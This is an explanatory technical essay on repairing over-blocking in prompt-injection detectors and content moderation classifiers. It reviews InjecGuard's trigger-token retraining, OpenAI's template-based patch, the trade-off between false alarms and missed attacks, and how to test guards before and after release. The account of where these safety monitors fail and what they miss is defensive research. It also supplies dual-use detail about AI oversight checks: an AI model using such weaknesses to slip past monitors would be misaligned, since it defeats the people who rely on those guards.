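In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) carried out the whole process on a prompt injection detector. They first trained the detector, a small language model, on public data. They then fed it every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged was a candidate trigger. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless texts containing one, two or three of these tokens, then retrained the detector from scratch with these texts included. They call the method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free".

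NotInject is a set of 339 harmless prompts built to test the result. The prompts use words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless prompts. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote the prompts around the remaining ones. The table shows error rates for successive versions of the detector.

| Training | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks missed |
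|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 24.8% | 21.5% | 29.8% |
| Plus 435 synthetic attacks | 35.7% | 18.6% | 24.1% |
| Then fine-tuned with the harmless trigger texts | 31.9% | 17.9% | 25.2% |
| Retrained from scratch with all of these | 12.7% | 14.3% | 22.6% |

Fine-tuning the existing detector barely reduced over-blocking, while retraining from scratch cut it by nearly two thirds and also reduced misses. Fine-tuning takes less compute, but if it changes little, the new texts may still be useful.

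NotInject is a fairly easy test of this repair, though, because Li and Liu used the same model and the same kind of instruction to write the test prompts and the new training texts. On difficult harmless prompts from another benchmark, PINT, the repair lowered over-blocking only from 12.1% to 8.9%. The finished detector also flagged 24% of the harmless prompts in WildGuard's test set.

Later work has found the same contrast with other detectors. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, retrained detectors with harmless texts that resemble attacks. This nearly eliminated over-blocking on purpose-written test prompts but left much of it on security-related prompts from public collections. Adding more texts of the same kind didn't close the gap. They also tried every threshold and found none at which a detector had an F1 score of at least 0.95 and flagged at most 10% of the public prompts. The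 lowest flagging rates that met the F1 requirement averaged 23% to 28%, depending on the model. They chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so false alarms should be rarer in ordinary traffic. They didn't test whether adding texts from similar public sources would help, which seems the obvious next step.

Several newer models do better on NotInject than InjecGuard does. *CourtGuard* (2025) reports that detectors built on general language models scored above 90%, with a high of 99.1%. Lek and colleagues' guard, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the 339 prompts. Llama Guard 3 also scored 99.7% in Li and Liu's test, but it missed 72% of the attacks. Kholkar and Ahuja's very poor results for InjecGuard are hard to use because their label outputs may have been swapped.

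### How OpenAI patched its moderation model

Markov and colleagues looked for over-weighted phrases in a classifier based on a small GPT model. They greedily removed tokens from each training text until the classifier's score fell below 0.8. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16, leaving mostly the phrase responsible for the high score. They compared these phrases with keyword lists and other companies' classifiers and estimated that about 97% were unsafe. They read the other 3% and found that the classifier sometimes relied on full stops, memorised whole training examples or handled misspelled words poorly.

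One over-weighted phrase was "all immigrants", which appeared in 21 training texts, 17 of them hateful. Red-teamers found that the classifier also gave high hate scores to texts with "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were short tweets. They found the same problem in harmless texts with "black", such as a sentence about hating black cats.

To correct this, the team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people or an object, such as "black blanket". The sentences about people are hateful and those about objects are harmless, so neither the insult nor the word "black" is enough to predict the label. After the team added 69,000 curated synthetic texts, the classifier's AUPRC for hate on real traffic rose from 0.417 to 0.551. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

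The gain is real, but we can't tell from it how well the patch worked on the triggers, because the paper reports no error rates for texts with "black" before and after. The AUPRC for extremely graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. Adding 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic helped far more, raising the AUPRC to 0.843 for hate and 0.443 for graphic violence. Markov and colleagues say they could not fully eliminate the bias, and the word "gay" could still raise the hate score.

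The RealHarm results suggest that the balance of errors has since changed. OpenAI's moderation service missed most of the harmful conversations and blocked none of the corrected ones. The word "gay" still triggered commercial services when Hartmann and colleagues tested them in 2024.

### Repairs that add misses

A trigger is often real evidence of harm in some texts, so a guard that ignores it will miss more harmful texts. When Tasawong and colleagues discounted WildGuard's harm-linked words, its false alarms fell, but so did its recall. Li and Liu found a similar effect when they applied Wang and colleagues' shortcut mitigation method to their own detector. It reduced over-blocking on NotInject from 35.7% to 13.3%, almost as much as Li and Liu's method did, but raised misses from 24.1% to 34.5%.

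Li and Liu respond that harmless training texts avoid this problem because they show the detector how the words occur in harmless contexts without training it to rely on them less. Their figures only partly support this claim.

| Harmless trigger texts generated | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.7% | 24.1% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 19.5% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 22.6% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 28.9% |

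Going from 500 texts to 2,000 raised the miss rate by over nine points. The paper gives a single figure for each setting, so some of the variation could be noise, but the method clearly increases misses at some settings. The component-masking repair of Feng and colleagues had a smaller side effect, perhaps because a refusal is weaker evidence about harm than an attacker's vocabulary is.

### Repairs that strengthen another shortcut

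If a guard can no longer rely on "kill", it may rely more on something that often occurs with that word in the training data, such as "him" or "her". The training loss then stays low and results on the original test improve, even though the guard has only replaced one trigger with another.

The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that these models use a watermark as a sign of a cardboard carton, because many training photographs of cartons have one. Adding a watermark to test photographs of cartons raised accuracy on them by 40 points for a standard model and by 52 points for a model trained on restyled images to rely less on texture.

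That example is less clear-cut because the standard test set has only 50 cartons, so the difference is six photographs. Across all classes, watermarks lowered accuracy by 17 points for the restyled model and 27 for the standard model, which suggests that the restyled model relies less on the watermark. But the team also reports the problem on a second dataset, where they controlled two false cues exactly. Each cue matched the label in 95% of the training images, so only 0.25% of the images contradicted both. For a guard with two such triggers, a training set of 100,000 texts would contain just 250 of these counterexamples.

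The team's remedy, called Last Layer Ensemble, targets several shortcuts at once, but the developer has to know what kinds they are. For language models, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) listed the interaction of several shortcuts as future research. *MiMu* (2025) proposed a way to reduce several at once in transformers. With any method, the developer should measure each trigger separately, since a combined score could hide that the guard got better on one trigger and worse on another.

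### Repairs that add patterns of their own

Generated texts can introduce new triggers. In Li and Liu's experiment, adding 435 synthetic attacks to more than 70,000 training texts raised over-blocking on NotInject by 11 points, even though it made the detector more accurate on other texts. Markov and colleagues added twice as much synthetic text as they had labelled data, taking the labels from the generator's instructions rather than from a person, and this made their classifier worse. They suspect that synthetic data help mainly when a developer has few labelled examples.

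A model can also learn to recognise where a text came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets, of which six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. Any feature that identifies one of those eleven datasets also predicts the label. A separate classifier identified a text's dataset 96.6% of the time, and between 28% and 44% of the probes' top features depended on particular datasets being in the training data.

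A batch of generated harmless texts is another dataset with only one label. If the texts all open politely and are two sentences long, the guard may learn that polite two-sentence texts are harmless. Having the same generator also write harmful texts in that style would remove the clue. OpenAI's templates did this by producing both labels. Fomin found that reweighting, class balancing and two other standard remedies did not close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets, so avoiding the problem during data collection is better.

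### Tests that end up in the training data

The "all immigrants" texts in OpenAI's training data appear to come from HateCheck. They helped create a trigger, and HateCheck could no longer serve as an independent test of that model. InjecGuard's training data also include all 450 XSTest prompts.

Training on texts similar to the test texts has a milder version of the same effect. In Fomin's study, a probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on test texts from its training datasets and 0.912 on texts from a new dataset. Across four language models, the usual method of testing on other texts from the training datasets overstated performance by 8 to 16.5 points.

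Li and Liu kept NotInject out of InjecGuard's training data to avoid an unfair comparison. But they chose to generate 1,000 texts because that number gave the best average on their tests, which included NotInject. A developer who compares many versions of a guard on one test is fitting the guard to that test, if only slightly. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) similarly warns that its detectors' perfect scores on its own benchmark are not true held-out results, because the benchmark's designers knew what the detectors look for.

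### Checking the new model before release

Before retraining, the developer should write down the tests and the thresholds for passing them. After retraining, the developer should run the old and new guards on the same texts. The first test uses matched pairs that were not used in the repair. If the training texts used "kill" for programs and weeds, the test pairs should include other uses, such as killing time, and some pairs should come from real users. A repaired guard should give both versions of a harmless pair the same verdict. The test should also include pairs of real threats, with and without the word, to check that the guard still catches both.

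Next, the developer measures the false-positive and miss rates for each slice, at a threshold fixed in advance. A retrained guard may produce higher or lower scores for everything, so the old threshold may flag more or less content than before. In Shire and Kim's five training runs of one model, the best threshold on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The developer can set the new threshold on separate data, for instance so that the overall miss rate matches the old guard's, and then keep it fixed. A useful further check is to raise the old guard's threshold until it flags the slice as rarely as the new guard does. If its misses are then no worse than the new guard's, changing the threshold would have worked as well as retraining.

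Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much of the improvement is due to chance. Shire and Kim's lowest over-blocking rate for one model averaged 22.6%, with a spread of 5.8 points between runs. A two-point improvement in one run of such a model would be very weak evidence that the repair worked. The operator will release only one of the trained models, so that model must itself pass a test on texts that were not used to choose it.

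The developer then runs the discovery tools again on the new guard. The old trigger should now rank lower, but the words that have moved up matter more, especially the trigger's synonyms and words that often appear with it. A different tool from the one that guided the repair is more likely to find the remaining failures. The developer also needs to repeat older tests, because a change can cause new errors. *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports that adding one detector raised false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13 out of 339.

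### When the slice improves and misses rise

Suppose a guard handles a million messages a day, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the harmful messages containing "kill" are threats. The developer retrains the guard to stop flagging harmless uses of the word. The table compares the old guard with the new one, both at the same threshold and with the new guard's threshold lowered until it misses as many harmful messages as the old one did. All the figures are invented.

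| Messages | Old guard | New guard, same threshold | New guard, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 harmless with "kill" | 2,000 flagged (40%) | 400 flagged (8%) | 500 flagged (10%) |
| 985,000 other harmless | 19,700 flagged | 19,700 flagged | 20,685 flagged |
| 1,000 threats with "kill" | 50 missed (5%) | 140 missed (14%) | 120 missed (12%) |
| 9,000 other harmful | 900 missed | 900 missed | 830 missed |
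| All false alarms | 21,700 | 20,100 | 21,185 |
| All misses | 950 | 1,040 | 950 |

At the same threshold, the retrained guard does much better on the slice, and overall accuracy rises from 97.7% to 97.9%. But each day it misses 90 more threats while raising 1,600 fewer false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a missed threat is less than about 18 times as bad as a false alarm.

Lowering the threshold seems to solve the problem, since the total number of misses is back to 950 and there are still 515 fewer false alarms. However, the guard now misses 70 more threats and 70 fewer other harmful messages. If a false alarm costs 1, an ordinary miss 10 and a missed threat 50, the change in daily cost is

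70 × 50 − 70 × 10 − 515 × 1 = +2,285,

so the new guard is worse. At a cost of 15 per missed threat, the change would be −165 and the new guard would be slightly better.

The decision therefore depends on how bad the operator considers a missed threat to be, and the operator should settle that before seeing the results. A simple way is to limit how much the miss rate can rise for each severe kind of harm, for example to one percentage point. This guard would fail that test, and the developer would then add more real threats with "kill" to the training data and try again.

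The test set also has to contain enough threats to reveal the problem. With 50 threats, the old guard would miss two or three and the new one about seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 200, they would miss about 10 and 28.

### Watching the guard after release

The operator can first run the new guard alongside the old one, without acting on the new one's verdicts, and have people read a sample of the messages the two disagree on. After release, user appeals show where the guard still over-blocks. If successful appeals start to share a word that wasn't on the list, that word becomes a new candidate. The number of appeals is a poor measure of the error rate, since many people don't bother to appeal.

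Appeals also reveal almost nothing about misses, because people rarely complain that the guard let their harmful message through. Finding misses requires sampling messages that passed, and most of these are harmless. In one sample of prompts to OpenAI's models, only 0.04% concerned self-harm, so 10,000 random prompts would contain about four. Markov and colleagues therefore combine a random sample with messages that received high scores and messages on which the classifier was least certain. In their experiment, this mixture contained about 20 times as much self-harm content as a random sample alone. The random sample is still necessary because only it can include harmful messages that the guard confidently passed.

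Operators who buy a moderation service should keep testing it too, because the provider may change it at any time. Lakera Guard flagged 20% of the NotInject prompts with three trigger words in Li and Liu's 2024 test, and 58.5% in the 2026 test by Li, Yu and colleagues. The results for three detectors with public weights differed by at most nine percentage points between the two tests, so the most likely explanation is that the service or its settings had changed.
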